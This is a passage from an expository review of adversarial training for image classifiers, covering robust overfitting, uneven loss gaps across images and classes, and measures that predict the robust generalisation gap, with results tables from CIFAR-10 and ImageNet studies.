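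Theorists have also studied how sensitive adversarial training is to individual training examples. An algorithm that gives nearly the same network after one example is replaced should perform similarly on training and new data. Proofs of this kind usually assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes smoothly. Adversarial loss can violate the assumption, because a small change in the weights may make a different perturbation the worst one. *PRBench* (2025) describes an analysis by Xiao and colleagues from 2022 that allows for such jumps:

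$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\rVert \le \beta\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert + \eta.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the adversarial loss on one example, and $\eta$ is the size of the jump that can remain even when the two sets of weights are almost identical. The bound on the generalisation gap then has an extra term proportional to $\eta$. This is a reason to expect more overfitting in adversarial training, but a looser upper bound does not prove that the gap is larger.

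Adversarial training may also need more data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which robust learning requires many more labelled examples than standard learning, even for simple kinds of data. That would fit the benefit Rice and colleagues got from additional images.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. It proposes an alternative in which the attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class outscores the true one, while the trainer still minimises cross-entropy, so they no longer optimise the same quantity. Robust overfitting disappeared in the paper's experiments with this method.

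A model can fit attacked training images perfectly without losing robustness on held-out images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer, an image network built on attention, can be trained to near-zero adversarial loss and still have a small robust test error. The guarantee holds only when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise in the data and the perturbation is small enough.

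### What the average hides

The average gap on the training set can also hide large differences between images. In the experiment by Li and Spratling described earlier, 12.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a gap of at least 1 after adversarial training, meaning the attack cut the probability of the true class by a factor of at least 2.7. Another 12.1% had a gap of zero or less, so the attack did not raise their loss.

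Li and Spratling also measured how far they had to move each image in the attack's direction before the prediction changed. About 20% of the training images failed within the budget, and around 5% failed within a third of it. Roughly half withstood twice the budget. For about 14%, no distance in that direction changed the prediction, even when the image was unrecognisable to a person.

They call this last pattern "disordered robustness", because a sensible classifier should respond when an image changes beyond recognition. For some of these images, the attack direction lowered the loss and a random direction raised it slightly, so the attack had missed the worst perturbation. But the losses in both directions were so small that the error in the measured gap was probably small too.

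The same unevenness appeared with other training methods. Adversarial weight perturbation also makes small harmful changes to the network's weights during training, and robust self-training adds unlabelled images that another classifier has labelled. The table's last method, logit stabilisation, is a penalty that Li and Spratling designed to protect the most vulnerable images. The robust accuracy column covers test images, and the other columns cover training images.

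| Method | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation of gap | Mean gap, top tenth | Mean gap, bottom tenth | Gap of 1 or more | Gap of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.78% | 0.467 | 1.527 | −0.010 | 12.38% | 12.14% |
| Weight perturbation | 54.68% | 0.351 | 1.120 | −0.022 | 5.52% | 19.74% |
| Robust self-training | 57.68% | 0.443 | 1.378 | −0.011 | 9.96% | 20.87% |
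| Logit stabilisation | 55.95% | 0.196 | 0.633 | −0.047 | 0.14% | 12.00% |

Li and Spratling argue that uneven gaps result naturally from minimising an average. If a change in the weights raises the gap by 0.5 on one image and lowers it by 0.1 on each of ten others, the total gap falls by 0.5, so training favours the change. Weak training attacks may make this worse. If an attack moves an input value in the wrong direction, a steeper slope lowers the training loss, so training tends to increase the slope.

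To test whether unevenness contributes to overfitting, they trained an adversarially trained network for ten more epochs. For the most vulnerable tenth of the images in each batch, they added a penalty of $\eta$ times the squared distance between the clean and attacked logits (this $\eta$ is unrelated to the one in the stability analysis). They repeated the experiment with values of $\eta$ from 0 to 4.

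As the penalty grew stronger, the gap became more even across the training images. The average gap on test images fell even faster. Robust test accuracy also improved, but by less than the gap fell, partly because clean accuracy declined. The result links unevenness to poor generalisation, but the penalty also directly limits how far an attack can move the logits, which would reduce the loss gap even if evenness had no benefit.

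The comparison also shows that robust accuracy does not depend only on how even the gaps are. Robust self-training had the highest robust accuracy of the four methods, although its gaps were nearly as uneven as those of ordinary adversarial training. Its advantage probably came from the additional images.

Li and Spratling acknowledge that robust overfitting does not require uneven gaps. A large enough network could fit every attacked training image and have a gap near zero on all of them, yet still fail on new images. They saw a hint of this in their experiment, where the gaps became less uneven after the second reduction in the learning rate. Similar gaps across the training images can therefore mean either that the network is robust or that it has overfitted completely.

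### Differences between classes

Averages can also hide differences between classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured a ResNet-50's error rate on each ImageNet class. They trained the model further with ten-step PGD and tested it with 40 steps, using an L-infinity budget of 0.03. In a second version, they extended the training labels to record whether an image had been altered. The table gives the average error rate across classes, with the standard deviation between classes in brackets.

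| Training | Clean error | Error under attack | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.87% (15.65) | 94.06% (4.71) | 73.19 |
| Adversarial | 32.17% (17.78) | 70.32% (15.77) | 38.15 |
| Adversarial with extended labels | 26.69% (16.76) | 32.70% (15.33) | 6.01 |

Adversarial training made clean error vary slightly more between classes. Under attack, error varied least in the standard network, but only because the attack succeeded against almost every class. The accuracy gap in that network must still have varied considerably, with a standard deviation across classes of at least 10.9 points, the difference between the two standard deviations in the table. For the adversarially trained network, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 2.0 points, although the true figure could be much higher.

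The very small gap with extended labels needs checking with other attacks, because Amerehi and Healy report only a PGD attack, which may have failed to find the worst perturbations. The gap corresponds to a robust accuracy of 67.3%, whereas the adversarially trained ImageNet network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used for comparison reached 56.1% under AutoAttack at about half the perturbation budget.

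### Predicting the robust generalisation gap

Researchers have proposed many measures that might predict a network's robust generalisation gap from its training data. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues tested these measures on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. The networks differed in architecture, training method, optimiser, batch size, number of attack steps, and use of data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. Kim and colleagues measured each network's gap as its robust error on the test images minus its robust error on the training images, both under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

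They compared each measure with this difference using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table covers all the networks, those with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, and groups of networks whose adversarial training losses were within 0.1 of each other. The values for these groups are averages.

| Measure on the training images | All networks | Adversarial loss up to 1.5 | Similar adversarial loss |
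|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Probability margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Clean loss | −0.23 | −0.62 | 0.03 |
| Norm of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| Divergence between clean and attacked outputs | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.06 |
| Sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 |

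The best predictors were adversarial loss and the probability margin, which is the true class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. Networks with a lower adversarial loss on the training images tended to have a larger robust generalisation gap. This partly follows from how the gap is defined, because a low adversarial loss usually means few errors on attacked training images, which leaves more room for the error to rise on test images. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none had a robust test accuracy above 65%. The highest robust test accuracies occurred at adversarial training losses between 0.5 and 1.0, so reducing the loss further may be counterproductive.

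Kim and colleagues found that, among networks with similar adversarial losses, the norm of the input gradient was the best predictor of the generalisation gap. A larger norm went with a smaller gap. They measured the gradients on training images, where Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen them shrink while they grew on test images. A very small gradient on the training images can therefore be a sign of overfitting, even though steep gradients make a network vulnerable.

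Other measures worked only under particular conditions. Boundary thickness, which extends the margin to the region between a clean image and its attacked version, predicted well for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training but not across all training methods. Measures based on weight size improved when all the networks had the same architecture. Path norm, one such measure, became much more useful after the researchers excluded networks with a high adversarial loss.

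Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. It had almost no correlation with the generalisation gap across all networks, although several explanations of robust overfitting rely on sharp minima. Among networks trained without early stopping and with an adversarial loss of at most 1.5, the sharper ones tended to generalise better. Methods that flatten the loss may still improve robustness, but sharpness does not seem reliable for comparing networks.

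No measure worked consistently when Kim and colleagues changed one training choice at a time. When only the architecture varied, for example, the gradient norm had an average correlation of −0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.56, so the correlation often changed sign. The gradient norm and the measures based on loss or margin remained useful across more than 100 RobustBench models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The main experiments used only ResNet-type networks and a fairly weak attack, which may have led them to overestimate the robustness of some networks.

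Adversarial variance was not among the measures, although it is the difference between two that were, adversarial loss and clean loss. The closest single measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's clean and attacked outputs. With $p_k$ and $p'_k$ for the probability of class $k$ before and after the attack, and the clean probabilities as weights, it is

$$\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{p'_k}.$$

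The loss gap is just the logarithm for the true class, $\log(p_y/p'_y)$. If the network gives the true class a clean probability close to 1, the other terms in the divergence nearly vanish and the two measures almost coincide. They differ more when the network is unsure or wrong. Across all networks, the divergence had a correlation of −0.45 with the generalisation gap, so networks whose outputs changed less on the training images tended to generalise worse. Among networks with similar adversarial losses, the correlation was close to zero.

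Adversarial variance would probably do no better in that last comparison. If two networks have the same adversarial loss, the one with the lower clean loss has the larger gap, so the gap ranks them in the opposite order to clean loss. Clean loss had an average correlation of only 0.03 within these groups, which implies a value near −0.03 for adversarial variance. The estimate is rough because adversarial losses within a group could differ by up to 0.1, but it suggests that the training gap adds little information about generalisation beyond adversarial loss.
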